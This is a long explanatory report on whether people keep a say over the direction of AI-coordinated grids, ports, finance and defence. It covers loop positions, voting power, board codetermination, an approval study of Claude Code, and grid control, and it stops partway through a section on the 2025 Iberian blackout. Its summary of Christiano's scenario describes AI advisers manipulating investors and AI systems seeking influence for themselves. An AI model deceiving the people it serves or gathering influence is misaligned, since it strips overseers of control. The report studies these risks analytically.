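# Whether Humans Stay Strategically Relevant When They Act Only Locally

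## The question, and where it comes from

Software already runs much of the daily operation of electricity grids, ports, financial markets and armed forces. AI may come to coordinate such systems across continents while people still make many small decisions inside them. This report asks whether those people would remain strategically relevant. A group is strategically relevant to a system when the system's direction depends on what the group does or could do, so that whoever or whatever steers the system must take the group into account. Direction means the system's goals, priorities and long-term development, not its day-to-day operation.

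Imagine a coastal region on a weekday some years from now. Early in the morning, an operator in the grid control room reads and confirms a plan to take a power line out of service for repair. At the port, a docker climbs to an automatic crane that has jammed with a container in mid-air and clears the jam. Over lunch, a saver picks one of five pension funds on her phone. Late in the afternoon, an officer reviews a target that a computer has proposed and approves it.

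Each of them made a local decision, a choice limited to one place, task or case inside a larger system, and each could have chosen otherwise. Meanwhile software, rather than anyone in the story, worked out which power lines the region will build over the next twenty years and which ports will get the deep-water berths. It also moved the pension money between industries and ranked the threats that the armed forces prepare for.

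### The layers of an automated system

Control engineers have a standard picture of such systems, which *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes as three layers that recur in both natural and engineered systems. A slow top layer makes the complicated decisions and sets the objectives, such as which places a vehicle should visit. A middle layer computes a path that meets those objectives, and a fast bottom layer keeps the system on that path.

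A continental grid or a shipping network works over much longer spans of time, and it helps to count four layers.

| Layer | Electricity | Ports and shipping | Finance | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical operation | Holding the frequency steady, opening and closing switches | Lifting and moving containers | Executing trades | Sensing, moving, firing |
| Scheduling | Which power stations run tomorrow | Which ship gets which berth | When a fund buys and sells | Which unit takes which mission |
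| Planning | Which lines and plants to build or retire | Which terminals and routes to expand | Which industries get long-term capital | Which weapons to buy, where to base forces |
| Goals | How to trade cost against reliability and emissions | Whose cargo matters most, how much spare capacity to keep | What return, at what risk, for whom | What to defend, and at what price |

Direction is set mainly in planning and goals, but its effects also appear in the rows above them in the table. In physical operation, it appears as a set-point, the target value that an automatic controller works to maintain, such as the 50 hertz frequency of Europe's grids. In scheduling, it appears as a ranking of plants. If the scheduling program minimises fuel cost and gives emissions no weight, a cheap coal plant runs before a more expensive gas plant every day, and a reader couldn't tell from any single day's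 schedule that someone had chosen this. In planning, direction determines what gets built. A transmission line may stand for 50 years, and every schedule in that time has to work with it. At the level of goals, direction is the choice of what the whole system is for.

Orders pass down from goals to operation, but information also passes back up. Planners read operating records, so a crane that jams every week may eventually affect an investment plan. Knowing that someone works at the physical end therefore does not settle whether they influence the other layers.

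### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Most writing about people inside automated systems describes them as part of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human was there to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise grave actions in autonomous weapons, and to provide data for further training in machine learning.

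*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the three positions. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the contrast between the first two. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) restates it, the process yields no output without the human in the loop, whereas the human on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, modify or override the output.

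By that test the grid operator and the officer are in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, divide infrastructure tasks similarly, leaving millisecond balancing of the grid to machines but wanting human approval before anyone reconfigures the network or restores service after a failure. The docker is closer to being on the loop, since the cranes run without him until something goes wrong, although he does more repair work than overriding. The saver fits none of the three positions, because she is a customer whose choice is one input among millions. Nobody in the story is over the loop, or "in command", Sharma and Pursiainen's term for the position from which people define goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and escalation thresholds.

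The prepositions suggest that being "in" the loop gives a person the most power, which is roughly right for a single decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates in-the-loop control the strongest of the three, and also the slowest. The order reverses for power over direction. An operator can approve four hundred switching plans a month and have no say in where the next line goes, while a board that never sees a switching plan decides how much emissions count in every schedule.

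Even human control over single decisions may be weaker than it sounds. Baum and Laux point out that someone can be formally in the loop and do little more than rubber-stamp. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers use "human in the loop" to imply a safety it does not establish. The role may also be temporary. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. A defence case was different, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. These are the expectations of only a few interviewees, but they work with such systems.

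### Disrupting a system and steering it

Suppose the docker leaves the crane jammed. A ship sails late, lorries queue at the gate, and perhaps the whole port loses a day. He has disrupted the port without moving it towards any future he might prefer. Disrupting a system means making it work worse or stop, while steering it means moving it towards a chosen outcome and having it stay there. Disruption requires only a weak point. To steer, a person needs different actions to lead to different, foreseeable results that last after the system recovers.

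The distinction matters because large automated systems can be very easy to disrupt, so the size of a person's effect on one is poor evidence that they have a say in its direction. Sharma and Pursiainen borrow the idea of "normal accidents" from the safety literature, in which small internal faults spread through a tightly connected network, often through electricity and communications, and grow into outages of the whole system. An operator who confirms the wrong plan at a bad moment could in principle black out the region, but the planning software would still be laying out the same lines the next morning. An inquiry might change the plans later, but hardly in a way the operator had in mind.

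People who can credibly threaten to disrupt a system may win a say over its direction in return for not disrupting it, which is how a strike works.

### From Christiano to *Gradual Disempowerment*

In 2019, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote an influential statement of the fear that people might stay busy but lose control over the direction of events. His essay *What failure looks like* begins by arguing that trial and error is very good at reaching goals that can be measured quickly, and that machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. He expects machine learning to help police reduce reported crimes far more than it helps them prevent crime, and to raise an investor's wealth on paper more readily than the investor's effective control over resources.

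Christiano writes that humans who think and talk about the future they want are now a powerful force in steering society. In his scenario, their influence weakens by comparison as optimisation for measurable goals gets stronger. For a while, people notice where the measures fall short, improve them and impose ad hoc restrictions. Then the system grows too complex for human reasoning to correct, and correction becomes another automated process with its own measurable goal. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, but "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

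People in this story still own shares, pass laws and give orders. Christiano's investors try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. The saver with her five funds could be one of these investors. The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends in a cascade that no human steers. A local shock knocks a few automated systems off course, their failures push others outside the conditions they were trained for, and the disruption spreads to the largest scale.

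Christiano describes a scenario and offers no data. He presents it as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", which roughly means building AI that tries to do what its users want. He grants that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. Later writers developed variants, including Andrew Critch's "production web" of automated companies.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) turned the worry into an explicit argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title names a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. It requires no plot by the machines and no sudden jump in their abilities. The argument has six claims:

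1. Large social systems such as economies and states now produce, by and large, outcomes that people want, but nothing about the systems guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
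4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse. Money buys influence over regulation, for example, and regulation then decides who makes money.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps unable even to sustain themselves. Kulveit and colleagues class that as an existential catastrophe.

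The second claim contains the central idea. Here, an institution is aligned with people to the extent that it gives them what they want. Explicit alignment comes from acts meant to shape what the institution does. *Position*, a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives voting and consumer choice as examples. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people, and nobody has to intend it. A state that relies on wage taxes and conscripts has reason to keep its population healthy, educated and fairly cooperative, whatever its rulers think of the people. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

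The third claim, which is less obvious, is that explicit alignment suffers as well. One reason to believe it is that votes count for more when the government also needs the voters' work and taxes. It is hard to test how much of today's alignment depends on people being needed, since no economy has ever run without them. Critics also dispute several steps in the argument.

The imagined region also fits the argument awkwardly, because Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about people whom AI has replaced, and the region's operator, docker and officer are all still working. Implicit alignment survives there only if the systems depend on them. A port may keep its dockers because nothing else can clear a crane, or because a contract requires it until next year, and counting the dockers would not show which reason applies.

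The phrase is a little older than the paper. Eisenpress (2024) asked in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* whether an AI takeover could happen gradually, and Duvenaud (2025) made the case to Guardian Weekly readers in *Will AI make us obsolete?* General news coverage followed in 2026. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described doom warnings as breaking into the mainstream, but it covered only weaponised and rogue AI. CBS News covered the gradual route on 19 October in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose summary quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, Landymore (2026) picked up the story in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, focusing largely on students and others who let a chatbot think for them. That worry is related but different, since a person who thinks for herself can still have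 no say over a grid.

### A trap in the question

The worry about the region is that people will have no strategic relevance, because they will act only locally and local action cannot alter a system's direction.

The argument depends on what "locally" means. If it means "in ways that cannot alter direction", the second premise is true by definition and the conclusion almost follows. It doesn't follow completely because relevance also depends on what a group could do. Governments take account of an army even when it stays in its barracks and alters nothing. Under this definition, the argument doesn't yet establish anything about grids or ports. Someone still has to support the first premise by showing that people really would end up with only powerless acts, and what would keep them there.

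If "locally" means only that a choice concerns one place, task or case, the second premise becomes an empirical claim that can be false. For example, each voter makes a local choice by marking one ballot, but elections can change governments.

So there are two questions. The first is whether anything would confine people to local action, or whether some would still take part in planning and setting goals. The second is whether local action has to be powerless. That may well depend on the system, since engineers design a power grid to cancel small deviations, whereas small trades together set a market price.

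## Taking part and making a difference

Suppose the grid operator had refused to confirm the repair plan. Her confirmation mattered if the power line would then have stayed in service, but it made little difference if the software would have sent the plan to a colleague who confirmed it ten minutes later. Her post and the procedure she follows are the same in both cases, so a description of her job isn't enough to tell whether her confirmation mattered.

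A person participates in a decision if they have a recognised place in the procedure, whether or not they affect the outcome. They have influence if a different choice by them would have changed the outcome or made a different one more likely. We can test for influence on a particular outcome by imagining that only the person's choice had been different, then working out whether the outcome would change once the consequences, including other people's reactions, had followed. Philosophers call this test counterfactual because it compares what happened with something that didn't happen.

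Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, turn the test into a formula. Applied to a vote on a motion, it reads:

power = P(motion passes if she votes yes) − P(motion passes if she votes no)

A voter has no power if her vote makes no difference to the motion's chances. The formula holds everyone else's vote constant because her vote can also carry information about how others vote. If she thinks like her neighbours, motions she supports will tend to pass, although her own vote may have had nothing to do with it. Winning is also a poor guide to power because even a voter with no power can win often. Gelman and colleagues show that if everybody votes by tossing a coin, a voter's power equals twice her chance of being on the winning side, minus one, so a voter with no power still wins half the time.

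Whether people make a difference depends on the outcome in question. The operator's choices may affect Tuesday's repair but not the region's next power line. People have inclusion without influence when they take part in decisions but the system's direction would be the same whatever they chose. Someone can also have influence without being included, as when a landowner with no seat in the planning process may get a line moved by refusing to let surveyors into her field.

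The test also has to cover groups. Suppose a board of 21 passes a motion by 15 votes to 6. No single supporter was decisive, since the motion would have passed without her vote, but the supporters did decide it together. If five of them had switched, the motion would have had only ten votes and failed.

### Arnstein's ladder

Complaints about inclusion without influence are much older than AI. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, looked at American urban programmes that promised poor residents a part in planning, and used a ladder of eight rungs to rank what the residents actually got.

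| Band | Rungs, from the top | What residents get |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | 8 Citizen control, 7 Delegated power, 6 Partnership | Full managerial power or most of the seats; at rung 6, the standing to negotiate and trade with officials |
| Tokenism | 5 Placation, 4 Consultation, 3 Informing | A hearing, or at rung 5 a chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Non-participation | 2 Therapy, 1 Manipulation | No real say |

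Arnstein uses "participation" more strictly than the definition above, which counts anyone with a recognised place as taking part, even on the bottom rungs of her ladder. Her article reproduces a French student poster that conjugates "to participate" through I, you, he and we, but ends with "They profit."

Consultation is the most important rung of Arnstein's ladder here because it is so easy to offer. Officials run attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings, and residents do get heard. But in a passage reprinted in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein calls consultation on its own "still a sham" because nothing assures residents that anyone will consider their concerns. Arnstein writes that people at this level have no "muscle", and so "no assurance of changing the status quo".

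The word "assurance" matters because consultation can give people influence without securing it. If a planner moves a road after listening to a hearing, the people who spoke have influenced her, so consultation can pass the counterfactual test. But it passes only while the planner chooses to listen, and the residents can do nothing if she stops. Arnstein ranks arrangements by how secure people's influence is, rather than by how much influence they had last year. Security is probably the better thing to rank for anyone worried about a slow loss of influence.

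Arnstein grants that the ladder is a simplification. For example, it leaves out the scope of the decisions people control. Residents may have complete control of a playground, which is the top rung, while the city decides without them whether to run a motorway past it. Similarly, the docker in the imagined port ranks high on the ladder when he clears a jammed crane, because he has almost full control over how he does it, but he has no say in how the port is run.

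Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*. They argue that a community's questioning of an AI system becomes symbolic unless it can alter the system's incentives, and they want a defined way for community feedback to pause or redirect a deployment. Their own example shows how hard this is to achieve. About 409 residents of Austin, Texas, met in five sessions in 2025 and 2026, and the resulting briefs informed recommendations for the city's AI policy. Styles and colleagues describe the residents as co-governors, but informing a recommendation looks more like consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder. To say whether the sessions made a difference, one would have to know how the policy would have read without them.

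### The chance that one vote decides

In voting, the influence of a place in the procedure can be calculated. Lionel Penrose worked out the basic result just after the Second World War, while considering voting in the United Nations. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) restates his definition of a person's voting power as the probability that her vote is decisive if everyone else votes at random.

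Take one voter and n others, where n is an even number and the majority wins. Her vote decides only if the others split exactly in half. The derivation, which Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, set out in full, has three steps:

1. If each of the n others tosses a fair coin, there are 2ⁿ possible results, all equally likely.
2. The number of results with exactly n/2 votes on each side is n! / ((n/2)!)². Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the exact probability of a tie among the others.
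3. For large n, Stirling's approximation says that n! is close to √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ. Put that into the expression for a tie, and nearly everything cancels, which leaves √(2/(πn)).

The chance of a tie is one half with two other voters, about 8% with 100, and about 0.8% with 10,000. With a million it is about 0.08%, which is much more than most people would guess. Each voter's power is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so a hundred times as many voters leave each one with a tenth of the power.

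A voter in a real election has far less power than the coin-toss model implies. Under that model, an election with a million voters would typically end within about a tenth of a percentage point, but large elections are usually decided by much more. Gelman and colleagues count about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, of which about 500 ended within 1,000 votes and none in a tie. Margins are wider than the model predicts because people read the same news and live through the same recessions, so their votes move together. Życzkowski and Słomczyński note that in the extreme case where everyone in a state votes the same way, a citizen's power is inversely proportional to the number of voters rather than to its square root.

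The coin-toss model is still useful for describing the power that the rules alone give someone, before anything is known about what the voters want. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) spells out the model's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is equally likely to choose either side. When either assumption fails, the same seat can give its holder much more power or none.

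### Seven seats out of twenty-one

Suppose a company board has 21 seats and a motion needs 11 votes to pass. Workers' representatives hold seven seats and always vote together. Their power depends on how the other fourteen members vote.

If the owners' fourteen directors also vote together, they win every vote by themselves. The workers hold seven of the 21 seats, but the result is the same whether they vote yes, vote no or stay at home. In game theory, this makes them a null player, a participant whose joining or leaving never changes what any group can achieve. A null player's Shapley value, another measure of importance, is also zero.

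If the owners split into blocs of eight and six while the workers still vote as a bloc of seven, no bloc has 11 votes, but any two together have at least 13. Each bloc therefore decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, so all three have equal power.

Finally, suppose the other fourteen directors have nothing in common and vote independently at random. A motion needs at least four of their votes to pass if the workers' seven votes are for it, and at least eleven if they are against it. So the workers decide the outcome whenever between four and ten of the others vote yes.

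| How the other 14 seats vote | Chance that the bloc of seven decides |
|---|---|
| Together | 0% |
| In blocs of eight and six, each at random | 50% |
| As 14 individuals, each at random | 94% |

The seats, the rules and the seven people are the same in every row, so one can tell little about influence from counting seats without knowing whether the others act as a bloc. Gelman and colleagues give a four-member example in which votes of 12, 9, 6 and 2 are equivalent to votes of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The member with 12 votes has no more power than the member with 6, and the member with 2 has none.

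This gives the other directors a reason to stick together. Gelman and colleagues find that, under random voting, joining a coalition generally helps its members and hurts those outside it, and that average power is highest when nobody forms a coalition. In separate work on voting blocs, Gelman puts the size that most benefits a bloc's members at about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or roughly six on a board of 21. He expects groups to keep forming and dissolving coalitions as each tries to keep its power, so a null player on a divided board may later gain power. However, owners who share an interest in profit are likely to stay united on the questions where workers would most like to divide them.

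The arithmetic covers only votes. Someone who is always outvoted may still persuade a colleague, learn something useful from the board papers, or remind the others that the people who elected her can walk out.

### Worker seats on German boards

A change in German company law comes close to a test of the example. German stock corporations have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. From 1952, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to let its workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board. A law of August 1994 kept this requirement for existing stock corporations but abolished it for those founded on or after 10 August, unless they grew beyond 500 employees.

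Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, treated this as a natural experiment because the cutoff date split similar firms into two groups almost at random. The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, and they found no sign that founders had timed their paperwork around it. They compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the date with those founded in the two years after. They also made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to remove any effect of being a slightly older firm. The law changed who sat on the boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3.0% in those founded afterwards.

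Giving workers board seats barely changed wages. The estimated effect on what a firm pays, after adjusting for who works there, was between 0.4% and 2.3%, and the main comparison ruled out anything above 4%. By comparison, unions in the United States are associated with wages 10 to 20% higher. Workers in firms with worker board seats also didn't get a larger share of what their firms produced. Jäger and colleagues found that these firms had, if anything, more buildings, machines, patents and other fixed assets per worker, perhaps by half, although the margins of error were wide. Some economists had predicted that owners would stop investing for fear that workers would take the proceeds.

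If only votes count, a third of the seats facing united owners should have no effect on wages, so the wage result fits the null player well. It does not show that German workers have no influence, because the firms without worker seats still had unions, and many had works councils, the elected bodies that deal with matters such as hours and dismissals inside a workplace. The experiment measures what board seats add to these. It is also mainly about wages, which supervisory boards do not set directly. Jäger and colleagues looked for larger effects in industries where fewer firms follow a collective wage agreement, but did not find them.

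The investment result is harder to explain if the workers' representatives were a null player, who should have left investment unchanged. They may have taken a longer view than the shareholders and persuaded the board. Or managers may have wanted to run a larger firm and found allies in the representatives. In either case, the representatives would have had influence without having the votes, and over something much closer to the firm's direction than pay. The estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but they are a reason not to treat a losing vote as proof of irrelevance.

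Most decisions on these boards are unanimous, so the minutes don't show whether the workers' representatives make a difference. The owners may have made concessions before the vote to keep the peace, or the representatives may have agreed to what they couldn't stop.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews surveys and interviews with worker representatives in several countries under codetermination, which gives workers a part in running firms. About 30% of Finnish board representatives thought they could improve working conditions, 15% thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategy. Representatives generally said that managers settled strategic questions in private and presented them only after deciding. People can misjudge their own influence, but these answers suggest that the representatives had the most influence over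 working conditions and the least over strategy.

More seats need not give workers much more influence. In German firms with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, breaks ties. If both sides vote as blocs, the workers are a null player despite holding half the seats. They have true parity only in larger coal, iron and steel firms. An older study by Jan Svejnar found that wages rose by about 6% when those industries adopted parity in 1951, but it relied on industry averages. A study of the firms with a tie-breaking chair found slightly lower wages, apparently in exchange for protection from layoffs.

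Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that a French reform of 2015 had effects similar to the German ones, although French labour relations are far more hostile. In Finland, firms and workers negotiate the form of representation and usually settle on something closer to sharing information. Wages there rose slightly and productivity rose more clearly. An arrangement lower on Arnstein's ladder therefore seems to have made at least as much difference as a third of the votes, which complicates her ranking. But owners also want higher productivity, so the increase shows that managers used what workers told them without showing that workers changed the firm's purpose.

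### Approving an AI agent's work

Elections and boards count votes, but the operator and the officer in the imagined region approve or reject a machine's proposals one at a time. Programmers already work this way. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of these permission requests and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

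The 97% approval rate doesn't show that the users have no influence. If three of a hundred requests are harmful, a careful reviewer who rejects those three has the same approval rate as a bored one who rejects three at random and will usually miss all the harmful ones. A reviewer may even approve everything because she has so much influence. For example, an adviser who knows that a minister will refuse any scheme over budget brings her only schemes within it, and she signs them all.

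Telling careful reviewers from bored ones requires inserting a request they should reject. Anthropic had a research firm do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

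By the counterfactual test, each tester's position carried complete influence over a single command, because in ordinary use the user decides whether the command runs. But for a person's wishes to shape an outcome, her choice also has to depend on what she wants, and that link failed. A person who would approve anything contributes nothing by having a veto. Permission requests make the outcome depend on the user's choice, but they don't make her choice depend on her wishes, and asking more often seems to weaken that dependence.

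The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But the fall over a session is what you would expect from anyone who has just approved fifty harmless requests in a row.

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people object much more readily when asked about the overall plan than when asked about the next step. A user can compare a plan with her own purpose, and rejecting it can redirect dozens of later commands. A single command, read on its own, often gives her little to object to. If so, a person's judgement may shape the result more through approving one plan than through approving a hundred individual commands.

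There are also more mundane explanations. Most individual commands are probably safe and deserve approval, whereas a plan contains more choices that a user might dislike. Users may also reject a plan just to have it polished. Approval rates alone can't show whether users have influence, because even when users reject a plan, the agent that wrote it can submit it again in different words. Replacing sound plans with bad ones and counting how many users notice would show whether they do, but nobody did this in Anthropic's study.

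## How a large system absorbs local actions: the electricity grid

When a programmer rejects an AI agent's command, the command doesn't run. In a large system, though, a person can get the local result she wanted without changing the overall result, because something elsewhere compensates. The system has absorbed her change by cancelling it or routing around it. The electricity grid is a good place to study absorption because engineers can calculate how much each local change affects the overall result.

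### The dial and the window

A thermostat is a simple feedback controller. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set-point on the dial, and adjusts the heating in proportion to the gap. The loop gain, L, describes how strongly it responds. Let r be a change in the set-point, and let d be the change in temperature that a disturbance, such as an open window, would cause if the heating didn't respond. The resulting change in temperature, y, is then

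y = L × (r − y) + d

Collecting the y terms and dividing by 1 + L gives

y = L/(1 + L) × r + 1/(1 + L) × d

With a gain of 99, the loop passes on 99% of a change in the set-point and 1% of a disturbance. Turning the dial up by one degree warms the room by 0.99 degrees. Opening a window that would cool the room by five degrees without the loop cools it by 0.05 degrees. Because of where she acts, a person at the window has to push 99 times as hard as a person at the dial to have the same effect.

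If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the controller cools the room by 0.99 degrees, as it would if someone turned the dial down one degree. People who supply a system's measurements may therefore affect it far more than people who do its physical work.

The formula describes a room whose temperature has settled and a heater running below full power. Once the heater reaches full power, it can't respond any further, so opening a second window has its full effect. If the thermometer reacts slowly, a high gain can also make the temperature swing up and down. The heater burns extra fuel to cancel the draught, so the owner pays more when the window is open, even if the temperature hardly changes.

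### From seconds to decades

Most of continental Europe shares one grid, which runs at about 50 hertz from Portugal to Turkey. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Four steps, each slower than the one before, keep supply and demand in balance.

| Step | Time | What software or machinery does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
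| Frequency response | Seconds | Power stations change their output as the frequency moves | How much reserve each operator must hold |
| Restoration by reserves | Up to about 15 minutes | A controller in each area sends out instructions every few seconds | When to call up the manual reserves, and when to override the controller |
| Dispatch | Hours to a day ahead | Market software selects the cheapest workable set of offers | What to offer, and what the market rules are |
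| Long-term planning | Years to decades | An optimiser looks for the cheapest set of investments | What counts as a cost, which futures to plan for, what to approve |

Suppose a 1,000 MW power station in Portugal fails. At first, the heavy spinning parts of generators across the continent slow the fall in frequency. Containment reserves are then typically active within 30 seconds, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators. Under ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, each area helps in proportion to its share of the reserve, wherever the failure happened.

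The reserve shares for 2025 add up to about 3,160 MW. That is slightly more than the 3,000 MW loss that operators have traditionally used as their worst case, according to the Italian energy regulator, ARERA. Portugal's share is 52 MW, so it covers only about 16 MW of the lost 1,000 MW. France covers about 163 MW, Turkey 113 and Spain 99. All the reserves are in full use when the frequency is 0.2 hertz away from 50, so this failure would lower it by about 0.06 hertz at most, to 49.94.

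The second step brings the frequency back to 50 Hz. A controller for the Portuguese area activates further reserves to replace the missing power, and the French and Turkish power stations return to their earlier output. The controller adds up any remaining error over time and keeps adjusting the reserves until the error is gone. For a lasting disturbance, L in the formula grows without limit, and the disturbance's effect on the frequency falls to zero.

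This works very well. In 2025, the frequency differed from its normal value by more than 0.05 hertz for only 13,922 minutes, less than 3% of the year.

Control-room staff intervene when the automatic reserves are not enough. They call up manual reserves, and they can freeze the controller or overwrite its measurements. If the frequency stays more than 0.1 hertz off target for five minutes, a coordination centre phones the control rooms whose areas are causing the problem. If the deviation persists, the centre starts a conference call with operators in several countries, who agree on what to do.

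Grid operators can also change the frequency deliberately. Some clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the electricity supply, so they drift if the frequency is slightly off for long. When the drift exceeds 20 seconds, an operator known as the Time Monitor changes the frequency set-point to 50.01 or 49.99 hertz for the whole next day, and every other operator has to apply it. At 50.01 hertz, the clocks gain about 17 seconds a day. If a factory owner switched off 160 MW of machinery, the frequency would also rise by roughly 0.01 hertz, but the controllers would bring it back down within about a quarter of an hour.

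But the Time Monitor has very little choice. The rules fix both when to change the set-point and by how much, unless the drift exceeds 60 seconds. The operators who agreed on the rules made the real decision and the Time Monitor carries it out, so a person with access to a control may have no more say over it than someone without access.

Dispatch absorbs local actions more loosely. When an owner withdraws a power station from the next day's market, the software takes the next cheapest offer, and customers notice at most a slightly different price. Operators buy containment reserves in a similar way. ENTSO-E's *Frequency Containment Reserves (FCR)* describes daily tenders in which a common algorithm picks the combination of bids that keeps total cost down.

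In long-term planning, the nearest thing to a set-point is the definition of cost. For Europe's ten-year network plan, ENTSO-E's *TYNDP 2026 identification of system needs methodology for consultation* sets out a method of choosing investments in the electricity network and storage to minimise total system costs. If villagers block one power line, planners can rule out that route and run the calculation again. They will often find an alternative that costs a little more. Sometimes there won't be one, or it will cost so much that the region's grid gets built differently. A local refusal is more likely to last in planning than in the control room, because nothing in planning corrects the result every few seconds.

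### What AI does in the control room

Very little of this automation is AI in the modern sense. The controllers that keep the grid's frequency steady follow a short formula with a few settings, and operators used them long before modern AI. In 2025 and 2026, control room operators have mostly used AI to read documents, make forecasts and get advice.

California has gone furthest among the clearly described cases. Its grid operator coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives over 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service, plus 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that reviewing these requests took about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages. Each night, AI agents now check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. Reviewers start their day with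 the results and make the final decisions.

Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that sells the software, so the account is likely to be favourable. It also doesn't include how often reviewers overrule the agents. That figure would help, but as with Anthropic's paid testers, readers would also need to know how many bad recommendations the reviewers miss. The operator in the imagined region, who confirms a repair plan each morning, could already be doing the reviewers' job.

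Other operators are moving more slowly. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026. Participants exchanged ideas about what this could look like, according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026). *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities are using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had done or why, which is a good reason not to let it operate switches. *Market Insight*, from the consultancy Verdantix, also describes AI as still limited in real-time autonomous control.

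European law would allow more automation. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in electricity supply. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act doesn't forbid fully automated operation, but requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them.

AI is also entering the studies that precede construction. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning. Interconnection studies determine what a new power station or data centre needs before it can connect to the grid. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to speed up these studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards AI agents that would run simulations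 for European grid operators, with human oversight as one of the requirements.

These projects are at an early stage, and engineers still approve the results. But a study that makes one site look cheap and another expensive can affect the grid for decades, while a mistake in tomorrow's outage schedule usually affects it for a day. If operators keep tighter limits on AI in switching than in these studies, people could still control the equipment while AI does more and more of the work that determines what gets built.

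### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage that was too high. An expert panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators investigated for almost a year, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's final report.

Voltage is controlled more locally than frequency. A power station in Turkey can help hold the frequency in Portugal, but controlling the voltage in southern Spain requires equipment nearby. That equipment supplies or absorbs reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that swings back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing more of it lowers the voltage. Generators disconnect to avoid damage if the voltage goes too high.

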